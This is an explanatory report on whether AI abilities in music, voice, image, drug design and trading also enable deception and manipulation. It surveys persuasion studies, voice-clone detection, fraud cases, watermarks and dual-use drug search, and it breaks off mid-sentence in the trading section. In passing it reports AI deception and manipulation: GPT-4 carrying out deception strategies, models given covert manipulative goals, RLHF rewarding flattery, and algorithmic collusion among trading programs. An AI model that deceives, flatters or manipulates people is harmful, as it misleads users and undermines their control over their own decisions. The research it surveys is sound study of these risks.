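# How AI's creative, scientific and forecasting abilities relate to its power to deceive and manipulate people

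## The claim that useful abilities also make deception possible

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems compose music, propose new medicines, model financial markets and forecast events. They also write phishing emails, imitate the voices of real people and change voters' minds. A common argument is that whatever makes a system good at composing or forecasting also makes it good at misleading people, so progress in useful work also increases the danger. If this is true of all useful abilities, nobody can develop them without also making deception possible, but if it is true of only some, developers and regulators can restrict those and keep most of the benefits.

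Ana Santos Rutschman, a law professor at Saint Louis University, gave an early popular statement of this claim in *Artificial intelligence can now emulate human behaviors* (2019), an essay first published by The Conversation and republished by Phys.org on 5 April 2019. She began with a Google app that harmonised any melody in the style of Johann Sebastian Bach, having learned how melody and harmony relate from 306 of his works. She also described Lyrebird, a voice-mimicking program whose makers had released a fabricated conversation between Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and a text generator that OpenAI had judged too believable to release. These programs still made mistakes. The Bach app, for example, let her enter parallel fifths, which Bach avoided. She expected such mistakes to become rarer and the improvement to bring both better health care and better deception.

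Nearly all her examples involve imitation, where a useful ability is easily turned to harm. A program that restores a patient's voice, for instance, can also fake a politician's. She gives medicine one sentence and does not mention markets or forecasting, so her examples are not enough to extend the argument to those fields.

### The argument in steps

The general argument is that composing a chorale, finding a drug, trading shares and forecasting an election all rest on a few operations. The system learns patterns from past examples, generates candidates such as chords, molecules, trades or scenarios, predicts what would follow from each, and keeps the promising ones. Misleading someone takes the same operations. The system learns what honest messages look like and how people respond to them, generates possible messages, and predicts which one the target will believe. So, on this argument,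 a system that gets better at composing, discovering and forecasting also gets better at misleading people.

Useful abilities and deception rely on the same operations only when those operations are described very generally. Chess and rain forecasting also match at that level, yet no one expects a system that gets better at forecasting rain to get better at lying. A model that predicts which molecule will bind to a protein has learned nothing about which sentences people will believe. Whether the argument holds for a given system depends on what that system has learned, and from what data.

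### How a language model acquires its abilities

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion concerns language models, which are trained to predict text and can write, converse and reason as a result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make them. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to improve the next prediction. Over billions or trillions of examples, the model develops internal representations of whatever helps it predict.

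Much of the text that language models are trained on shows people trying to influence each other, as in sales letters, court speeches and detective novels. A model can plausibly predict a con man's next line better if it somehow represents what the victim wrongly believes, so developers would not have to train the ability to deceive separately.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The training objective is to maximise the reward. In mathematics or code, the reward can be for a correct answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that human raters approve of, and people sometimes approve of flattery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this method among the ways developers might unintentionally train models to manipulate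 users.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that useful and deceptive abilities are "the same" can mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another at all.

The weakest version of the claim is that a single model can do both useful and deceptive work, which can be tested by giving the same model a task of each kind. This is not in serious doubt for general-purpose models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran persuasion experiments with general models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4, which people also use for office work and programming, and steered them with written instructions. Anyone who can use such a model for a good purpose can therefore try to use it for a bad one, but this does not show that the two abilities improve together.

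Another version of the claim is that developers use the same methods to build useful models and separate, harmful ones. Assessing it requires looking at the training procedure and how much work it takes to adapt that procedure from one use to the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, alongside chatbots and image generators as a product of deep learning, the layered style of training just described. An advance in deep learning can therefore spread to all of them. But AlphaFold 3 itself cannot persuade people. To build a deceptive system, someone would have to collect different data, choose a different objective and train another model, and restricting AlphaFold 3 would not prevent that.

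The strongest version of the claim is that one underlying skill serves both uses, so improving the useful ability also improves the harmful one. Only this version supports the conclusion that progress itself is dangerous, and it is by far the hardest to establish. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a correlation between the two abilities across models is not enough. A test has to change one of the two abilities, hold unrelated abilities constant, and measure whether the other one changes.

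The most likely candidate for such a skill is theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an agent that plants a false belief on purpose has to recognize that others can hold false beliefs, and must make creating that belief a sub-goal of its own plan. A tutor needs much the same awareness to find out what a pupil has misunderstood. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) says that theory of mind can enable both beneficial and harmful capabilities.

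Psychologists had long known that children start lying at about the time they begin to understand other minds, but as South Carolina Public Radio (2015) explained, this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned three-year-olds who had been unable to lie to one of two courses. One course taught concepts about mental states, and the other taught concepts about physical things. The children who had learned about mental states began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. Because the assignment was random, the training is the best explanation for the difference.

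The evidence for language models in this literature is less clear. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports work by Thilo Hagendorff in which GPT-4 carried out deception strategies while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. This result fits the shared-skill idea, but it also fits other explanations, because the review leaves open whether the gain came from model size, memorising larger datasets or newer post-training. In the social deduction game Hoodwinked, GPT-4 playing the killer escaped detection more often than smaller models did, but the reason is similarly unclear.

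*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from tests of cooperation and coordination that neither making models larger nor using the standard methods to improve their reasoning reliably improves their social strategic behaviour. This is evidence against the broad claim that any gain in general ability also improves social skill. It is weaker evidence against a narrower claim about theory of mind and lying, because coordinating with a partner is a different task from deceiving one.

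Researchers can also look inside a model for mechanisms that useful abilities share with deception. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tests whether language models use the same internal mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The paper presents evidence for shared mechanisms, as opposed to the separate ones predicted by the rival hypothesis, functional specialisation. Understanding what a speaker means is different from deceiving someone, so this result does not settle whether useful abilities also make deception possible. But it suggests an experiment that could. Researchers could find a mechanism that a model uses for both tutoring and lying, disable it, and see whether both get worse.

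The claim that useful abilities and deception draw on the same skills may well hold for some abilities but not others. Theory of mind might help a model forecast how a parliament will vote, but it seems unlikely to help it find a molecule.

### Ability, disposition and opportunity

A model's skill at deception harms people only if something leads the model to deceive and there is someone to deceive. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accounts for this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess. It has them examine a model's propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its surroundings let it do) as well as its capabilities.

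An AI system can have the ability to deceive people without the disposition or opportunity to do so. OpenAI's unreleased text generator of 2019 could produce believable falsehoods, but it had no public audience while the company withheld it. A chatbot whose post-training makes it refuse to write scams may keep the ability to write them but lack the disposition, until a user finds wording that gets round the refusal.

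In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) separately measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and how far people's beliefs or behaviour change after they talk to it (efficacy). They compared a model explicitly told to use such tactics with one that had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Efficacy is also an imperfect measure of a model's ability, because it depends on who is listening and what they already think.

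Opportunity is easy to overlook because experimenters supply it by paying people to sit down and talk. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) centres a sceptical case on this point, arguing that study participants have already volunteered their attention, while a real-world campaign has to win it first.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Researchers use "deceive" and "manipulate" in incompatible ways, so the terms need defining. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most useful scheme for AI, and Akbulut and colleagues built their experiments on it. The paper illustrates the scheme with a fitness coach who wants a client to exercise more. This report uses the same example but makes the coach a chatbot.

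Persuasion is any influence meant to change what a person believes or does, so it includes everything a coach writes to get a client to exercise. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. For example, the coach explains the proven health benefits and points to the studies, which the client can inspect and still say no. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. If the coach shames the client about their body, the client might sign up just to make the feeling stop, even if everything the coach wrote was true. Deception is a type of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. If the coach invents a test result showing heart damage, the client may reason well but still be relying on false information.

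The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a language model. A chatbot that misremembers a statistic misleads the client without deliberately deceiving anyone, and it can be hard to tell this apart from deliberate deception in a transcript. El-Sayed and colleagues also cite a definition that doesn't require intent, under which AI deception is the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition is easier to test because it requires only a pattern in the outputs and a result the pattern serves.

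Not everyone groups the terms this way. El-Sayed and colleagues note that some writers confine persuasion to rational persuasion, which makes manipulation its opposite, while others extend it to force and threats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion and calls the line between them contentious. In the narrow sense, "the AI persuaded voters" implies that it used rational argument, whereas the broad sense leaves open how the AI did it. Most experiments record only that opinions moved, so their results support only the broad reading. Real conversations also mix the types, as when the coach cites good studies and shames the client in the same message.

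The scheme also separates process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from the way the influence works, so manipulation damages a person's control over their own decisions even when it fails or happens to leave them better off. Outcome harm is the harm that results from the influence. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still cause outcome harm, as when good arguments for a healthier diet trigger an eating disorder.

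Whether manipulation is judged by its process or its outcome determines what a regulator can prohibit. The EU's AI Act uses an outcome test, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues add a process test, partly because a developer can observe a model's tactics before release but not their consequences. Google DeepMind's announcement of their work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), makes the distinction less clear. It defines harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, which would exclude a coach who shames a client into better health.

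### How experiments measure persuasion

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues used the standard experimental design. People first rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a persuasive text conversation or to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Afterwards everyone rated the policy again.

Take an invented case. Two hundred people rate the statement "The town should build a tram line", and the average in both groups is 50. One hundred of them talk to an AI that argues for the tram, and their average rises to 59. The other hundred chat about gardening, and theirs rises to 51, perhaps because answering the question once made them think. The effect is the difference between the groups afterwards:

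59 − 51 = 8 points.

Papers usually call these percentage points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers spread. If the SD here is 25, the effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 SD.

An effect of 8 points is an average shift, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. All hundred people might have moved 8 points each, or twenty might have moved 40 points and the rest not at all. The estimate is also affected by chance. With groups of a hundred and an SD of 25, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from about 1 to 15 points. Halving its width takes four times as many people, which is why serious studies recruit thousands.

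The measured effect also depends on the control group. If the control group chats about gardening, the effect reflects everything the AI conveyed, including plain information. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that already favoured one side, so their effects show what the conversation added to one-sided reading. The same chatbot would probably show a smaller effect against the cards than against the gardening chat, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

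### Altman's forecast

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported the remark for Fox News as a warning, but it is also a forecast that can be checked.

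Whether Altman's forecast of superhuman persuasion has come true depends on what "superhuman" means, which his post does not specify. If it means beating the best available people in a text conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems moved opinions further than world-champion debaters and professional canvassers did. If it means moving the public at large more than human campaigners can, Tadepalli finds no sign of it in the elections of 2026. Altman also predicted that superhuman persuasion would come before superhuman general intelligence, which is harder to assess because he offered no measure of general intelligence.

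Altman's forecast also fits poorly with the strongest version of the argument. If persuasion simply rose with general ability, there would be no obvious reason for AI to surpass people at persuasion well before it surpasses them in general ability. The forecast makes sense if persuasion depends on a narrower set of abilities, or if people are easier to outdo at persuasion than at most other things.

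## Generating music, voices and images

The argument that useful and deceptive abilities go together is strongest for generated sound. Since 2022, researchers have used closely related programs to continue piano pieces, compose music from a written description and copy a person's voice from a few seconds of recording. In each program, a codec turns sound into numbered tokens, a model learns to predict the next tokens, and the codec's decoder turns those predictions back into sound.

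### Turning sound into tokens

A computer stores sound as a long list of measurements. A model that predicted raw sound at 24,000 measurements a second would have to choose each one from 65,536 possible values. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* by using EnCodec, a neural network codec that condenses every 320 measurements into one frame, which gives 75 frames a second.

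It then describes each frame with eight codebooks. A codebook is a numbered list, here with 1,024 entries, and each entry stands for a pattern of sound. The codec picks the entry in the first codebook that comes closest to the frame. The second codebook describes the error that remains, the third describes the error after that, and so on. Each pick is one token, so a second of speech becomes

75 frames × 8 codebooks = 600 tokens.

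Each choice among 1,024 entries takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the stream runs at 6,000 bits a second. The raw recording, at 16 bits per measurement, takes 384,000 bits a second, 64 times as many.

The model's task is now the same as a language model's, with sound tokens in place of words. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the tokens and x is whatever the user supplies (a text, a tune or a recording), the model learns the probability

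p(c₁, …, c_T | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | c₁, x) × … × p(c_T | c₁, …, c_T₋₁, x).

To generate sound, the program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Ten seconds of speech contain 6,000 tokens, which are slow to produce one at a time. Wang and colleagues therefore had one model predict only the first codebook's tokens one at a time, which takes 750 steps, and a second model fill in each of the other seven codebooks in a single pass.

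### Piano, songs and voices

In *AudioLM*, Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest evidence that one design works for both music and speech. They trained their system on speech, then retrained all of it on piano recordings with nearly the same settings. The speech version continued a three-second clip of an unfamiliar speaker with new, grammatical speech in the same voice, and the piano version continued a piece from a four-second clip.

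A model trained only on codec tokens kept the speaker's voice but produced something close to babble. Borsos and colleagues added a second kind of token that tracks content (words in speech, melody and rhythm in music) and had the system predict those tokens first. When they regenerated speech from the content tokens alone, the words stayed the same but the voice changed, and a program trained to recognise speakers identified the original speaker only 3.2% of the time. When the system also received the codec tokens of a three-second prompt, that figure rose to 92.6%. The system therefore represents words and voice largely separately, which is what a voice cloner needs to produce new words in an existing voice.

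Two systems from 2023 brought the method closer to a product. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) describes MusicGen, a system built at Meta that composes music from a description such as "90s rock song with a guitar riff". It can also follow a melody from another recording. VALL-E, which Wang and colleagues built at Microsoft, reads any text aloud in a person's voice, using a three-second recording of that person speaking.

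| System | Training data | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| AudioLM, speech version | 60,000 hours of English speech | 3 seconds of speech |
| AudioLM, piano version | 40,000 hours of piano | 4 seconds of piano |
| MusicGen | 20,000 hours of licensed music, mostly instrumental | A description, with or without a melody |
| VALL-E | 60,000 hours of English speech from about 7,000 speakers | A text and 3 seconds of speech |

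VALL-E clones a speaker's voice from a short recording. When Wang and colleagues withheld the recording from the model that predicts the first codebook, the score for similarity to the speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the rate of wrong words stayed at 5.9%. The system also copied the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room. The researchers warned that people could use it to impersonate a specific speaker.

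Music generation and voice cloning therefore share a method, but not necessarily a model. MusicGen has no input for a speaker's voice and learned mostly from instrumental tracks, so restricting it would not stop anyone from cloning a voice. But restoring a patient's voice and faking a relative's take the same model and the same kind of input, so any developer who improves one improves the other. Some newer products combine music generation with voice cloning. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes Seed-Music, an industrial song generator that includes vocal cloning.

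### What has replaced these systems

By 2026 many music generators start with random noise covering the whole clip and refine it into music, as most image generators do with pictures, rather than choosing tokens one after another as earlier systems did. In hybrid systems, a language model plans the coarse structure of a song and a noise-refining model renders the sound. MusicGen trained on 30-second excerpts, whereas Stable Audio 3 produces pieces of more than six minutes. Suno, the best-known commercial song generator, announced its version 6 in September 2026, and its maker has published little about how its systems work.

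Modrzejewski and colleagues compared 105 systems and concluded that all their basic methods were already known by 2023. Later systems differ in how they represent sound, whether they plan first and what further training they receive. They also differ in data and size, so nobody can tell which change produced which improvement.

Voice cloning has stayed closer to the original design. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports that language models that generate codec tokens still dominate openly available speech software. *VALL-E 2* (2024) presents VALL-E's successor as the first system to match human speech when copying a voice absent from its training data.

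### Images and video

An image generator usually works on a compressed version of the picture, a grid of numbers that a decoder can turn back into pixels. In one common form of training, called flow matching, the developers mix each compressed picture x with random noise ε:

x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε, with t between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture, the value of t and a description of the picture, and learns to predict the direction from picture to noise, ε − x. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the opposite direction, guided by the user's description. Video generators do the same for a stack of frames, which have to stay consistent over time. Borsos and colleagues list earlier systems that instead used the token method for high-resolution images and long videos.

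Useful and harmful picture generation overlap more than music and speech generation do, because the same image model can do both kinds of work without retraining. A model that can draw a flood for a film storyboard can draw one for a fake news report. *Synthetic Realities* (2026), a study of viewers, distinguishes clips made from text, clips made from a still image, and clips that extend existing footage. A family can use the still-image method to animate an old photograph, but anyone can also use it to make a real person appear to do something they never did.

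### Whether people can tell

In most of these studies people hear or see one item and say whether it is real, so guessing gives 50%.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, gave 308 listeners pairs of songs, one by a human and one that a user of the AI music generator Suno had posted online. When listeners picked one song as the AI's, they were right 53% of the time if the pairing was random, no better than chance, and 66% of the time if the two songs were similar. Similar pairs are probably easier because differences in genre and style no longer distract listeners from signs of AI, such as an artificial-sounding voice. These rates exclude the 43% of all answers in which people said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they could not tell, none of which was correct. The newest Suno songs in the test dated from February 2025, so current ones may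 be harder to identify.

*How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) cites a survey that the streaming service Deezer ran with the pollster Ipsos, which had the more dramatic and much-quoted headline that 97% of people cannot tell AI music from human music. The survey counted people, while Figueiredo and colleagues counted answers, so the two results do not conflict, but Deezer has a stake in the subject.

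Cloned voices fool people more often when nobody has warned them. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. They asked 304 listeners whether two clips came from the same person, without mentioning AI. Listeners accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time. They rarely confused two real people with similar voices, so they were not just answering yes every time. Another 300 listeners, who knew that some voices were artificial, correctly identified 60.8% of clones and 67.4% of real voices.

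*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found an even smaller gap. Its 50 listeners judged clones to be human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time. In a repeat with 50 more people, the figures were 70% and 72%. Voices that ElevenLabs had generated without copying a real person passed as human only about 40% of the time. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which may have taken away useful clues.

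Müller and Choong ran the largest listening test, an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments covering 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes overall, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. They recognised real speech 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7% in a similar game in 2021. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine recordings.

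That conclusion may be too strong. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judged the same human recordings to be human 81% of the time when the other recordings were invented AI voices, but only 62% of the time when the others were AI clones. Better fakes in the game could therefore explain the whole drop, without any change in how people hear speech outside the game. The players were also anonymous volunteers, and Müller has a second affiliation with Resemble AI, which sells one of the speech systems in the test.

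Smaller and older studies found similar but more varied results. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the synthetic parts of recordings, and the participants detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that estimated average accuracy for fake audio at 62%, though based on only eight results.

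In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 short video clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Viewers correctly told real clips from generated ones 62.5% of the time. That rate may not hold for an ordinary social media feed, because the clips had no sound and the researchers had chosen the generated ones partly for realism. On average, people predicted their own scores well but ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high against others. People whose certainty exceeded their accuracy were also more willing to share the clips. Still images may be harder to judge than video. In *Is this real?*, people beat a detection program on fake videos but struggled with fake images, which they tended to accept as real.

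Accuracy of 60 or 70% is close to useless when fakes are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 phone calls use a cloned voice, and that a listener performs as well as people did in the study by Barrington and colleagues. The listener suspects 6 of the 10 clones, but also 323 of the 990 real callers. Fewer than 2% of the suspected calls are fake, so a listener who hung up on them would mostly be hanging up on real people. In practice the listener would also catch fewer clones, because nobody would have warned them that some callers might be artificial. Prior information about possible fakes affects how well people recognise them, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026).

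### Impersonation fraud

Individual cases of fraud are much better documented than totals. Müller and Choong cite a February 2024 CNN report about a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake version of the company's chief financial officer. Barrington and colleagues describe another case from January 2024, when an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A magician had made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, which offered instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. The political consultant behind the calls was fined $6 million, and the telephone company that carried them was fined $1 million.

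These cases show that the fraud is possible and cheap, but not how common it is. Müller and Choong support their claim that it happens on a large scale with an FBI field office's warning about romance scams, a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte and a study by McAfee, which sells protection against scams. None of these is a good basis for estimating a total.

Any total could be too low or too high. Victims who never discover that the voice was artificial cannot report it, and the listening tests suggest there could be many of them. Other victims may blame AI when the caller was a human impersonator on a bad line. A scam that used a cloned voice may also have worked on the strength of its story alone. To measure what cloning adds, researchers would have to compare similar scams with and without it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) comes closer to this than most listening tests because it places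 human and synthetic voices in realistic scam scripts instead of using short clips without context.

### Why realism alone does not deceive

Even a perfectly realistic AI song misleads nobody if it is labelled as AI-generated. If a fraudster plays the same singing voice over the phone and tells a parent that it is their daughter, the parent forms a false belief about who is calling. The sound is the same in both cases, so the deception comes from the claim made about it. The fraudster also needs a recording of the daughter, the parent's number and a plausible reason to ask for money.

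An unlabelled AI song falls between these cases. A listener who thinks a human band made it also believes something false. This may happen often, since *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (2026) cites Deezer's July 2026 report that more than half of its new uploads were AI music. But the listener still gets the song they enjoyed, and loses far less than the parent does.

Realism still matters because it makes false claims easier to believe. A robotic voice would ruin the story about the daughter. Deception can also serve a good purpose. Lavan and colleagues mention Daisy, an AI voice that the telephone company O2 released to waste phone scammers' time.

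Labeling AI-generated media as such removes only part of its power to deceive. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, who watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some were told beforehand that the video was fake, but it still influenced viewers who had been warned. This is a problem for disclosure rules, which assume that people will disregard what they know to be false. The finding matters less for a song, which makes no claim about anyone.

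### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output so that a program can later recognise it. The software's maker has to include the watermark, and someone running an open model on their own computer can leave it out. It also has to survive editing. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that the hardest test for audio watermarks is passing the sound through a neural codec, even for watermarks trained to withstand it. Voice cloning relies on the same encoding and decoding. A codec keeps what is needed to rebuild the audible sound, so it is likely to remove a watermark that nobody can hear.

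Detectors look for traces that generators leave by accident, and under good conditions they do far better than people. When Borsos and colleagues asked ten raters to tell AudioLM's speech from real speech, the raters were right 51.2% of the time, while a simple classifier reached 98.6%. Müller and Choong's detector scored 94.5% overall. Its lowest score, 83.7%, was on speech from language models that generate codec tokens, the kind that dominates open software. Detectors also tend to fail on generators that were not in their training data, so newly released generators can evade them.

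Generated music is also harder to detect once it has been edited or broadcast. In *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026), five detectors all scored above 98% on clean songs from an old version of Suno. But music on radio and television is often short and has people talking over it, and Modrzejewski and colleagues report that this degrades detectors trained on clean audio. Changing the speed or pitch defeats detectors that rely on traces of the codec, and mixing human and generated parts defeats those that separate the parts before testing them.

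Detection software also raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. A detector that was right 94.5% of the time on both real and fake voices would flag 9 of the 10 clones among the 1,000 calls, along with 54 real callers, so only about one flagged call in seven would be fake. A detector's user can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence. The broadcast study did this by setting each detector's threshold so that it made no errors on 5,000 songs that predate modern generators, and by counting a song as AI only when all five detectors agreed. This stricter test misses more generated songs. That may be acceptable for a streaming service sorting its catalogue, but a bank trying to stop a transfer needs to catch most fakes. A parent on the phone gets even less help because, as Barrington and colleagues point out, most detection tools examine a recording afterwards and cannot check a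 call in progress.

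## Searching for better medicines and trading strategies

A cloned voice deceives people only when someone uses it to make a false claim. Programs that design drugs or trade shares work by searching, which requires no audience. The program proposes candidates, such as molecules or trading rules, ranks them by score, and then proposes new ones similar to those that scored best. It is looking for the x that maximizes f(x), where x is a candidate and f is the objective, the score its makers chose.

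The search works the same way whatever f rewards. Developers can even use it to train a chatbot to score high on persuasion. Someone can therefore cause harm just by choosing a harmful score. Harm can also happen by accident, because a score only approximates what developers want. For example, profit is a reasonable score for a trading program, but the program can earn the same profit by moving a price as by predicting it.

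### Designing drugs and proteins

Most drugs work by binding to a target, usually a protein in the body or in a germ. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* explains that in virtual screening, a model predicts which of millions of compounds are likely to bind, so that chemists don't have to test each one. One screen produced a new antibiotic candidate within weeks, according to *Artificial intelligence in healthcare and medicine*. Generative design invents molecules that are not in any catalogue. The program gives each candidate a score, which might rise with predicted binding and fall with predicted side effects, and keeps revising the candidates to raise it.

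A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it binds to. Protein designers usually split their work among several specialised models. RFdiffusion produces new shapes by refining random noise, much as image generators produce pictures. Other models then propose a chain of amino acids that should fold into each shape and select candidates for laboratory testing.

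In November 2026 a general-purpose model took over part of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. For one target, a receptor in the immune system, the model first suggested ways the designed protein might fit together with the receptor. It then wrote and ran programs to explore suitable shapes and amino acids.

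The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets, while specialised models supplied the amino acid chains and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 bound to their target (10.9%), with at least one success for each target. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, though in a separate experiment. GPT-6 did much better when it rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies that already worked, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound (70%).

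The general models may soon overtake the specialised one at designing shapes. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. But high scores on a computer test poorly predict how proteins perform in a test tube. Nearly nine in ten of the small proteins failed to bind even after software had selected them, and one that does bind must still be shown to be safe and effective in patients before it becomes a medicine.

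### The same search with a harmful score

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published a warning about their own drug-discovery software in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. The software normally searched for molecules that might help patients and avoided harmful ones. As an exercise for a conference on the misuse of science, the team changed its scoring to favour harmful molecules. Within hours the software proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted would be dangerous, none of which the team made.

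A technology is "dual-use" if it can serve both good and harmful ends. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to models in biology. Urbina's case is a clear and worrying example because the useful and harmful searches both rely on predicting toxicity. Better predictions make medicines safer, but would also make this kind of misuse more effective. The molecules were only predictions, and a person would still have to make one and find that it worked as predicted.

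But the case shows nothing about deception, because the software gave nobody false information and a toxic substance harms people whatever they believe. It is therefore not evidence that drug-design software could learn to manipulate people, which is a separate danger.

### Protein models that can also converse

RFdiffusion and AlphaFold 3 don't use language, so they cannot talk anyone into anything, however good they become. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a model for protein work that, like language models, improved predictably with more data and larger size. Although the training method used for text also worked for proteins, that is no reason to think that learning about proteins makes a model more persuasive.

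GPT-6.2, by contrast, can design a protein and then write an honest or misleading grant application for the project. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found a similar combination of abilities in an earlier model, which OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations in June 2026. With OpenAI's biological risk filters switched off, the model carried out protein-design work. It also scored higher than any previously tested model on three of four tests of knowledge relevant to biological misuse.

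GPT-6.2 could be used to deceive people, but blocking all access to it would also prevent its use for protein design and tutoring. Filters can be more selective, since they block particular requests and leave the model available for other uses.

Researchers could test whether skill with proteins improves skill at persuasion by training a general-purpose model further on proteins alone and then measuring whether people find it more persuasive.

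### How a trading program learns a market

A trading program can learn from its profits without anyone telling it how markets work. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied such programs in a simulated market based on a classic model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each period, a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, comes up for trade. A few informed traders know what it will be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. A market maker, who sees only the total of these orders, sets the price.

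Informed traders have a reason to hold back. If they buy heavily, the market maker infers good news and raises the price, which leaves them less profit on each share. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use a simpler version with two informed traders, in which the sums are easy to follow. Let v be the asset's true value, p its price and x one trader's order, with v and p measured from what everyone expected. Leaving out the noise, which averages zero,

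p = 0.47 × (total orders), and each trader's profit = (v − p) × x.

Suppose that the asset is worth one unit more than expected, so v = 1.

| | Orders of the two traders | Price | Profits of the two traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.24 and 0.24 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.27 and 0.27 |
| One breaks ranks | 0.80 and 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.30 and 0.20 |

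Both traders earn more when both hold back, but either can gain by not holding back while the other does. A human cartel therefore needs a way to punish members who cheat.

The programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations start with no knowledge of any of this. They use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with one number, Q(s, x), for every combination of a situation s and an order x. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. The number estimates the profit to expect, now and later, from placing that order in that situation. After each trade the program revises one entry:

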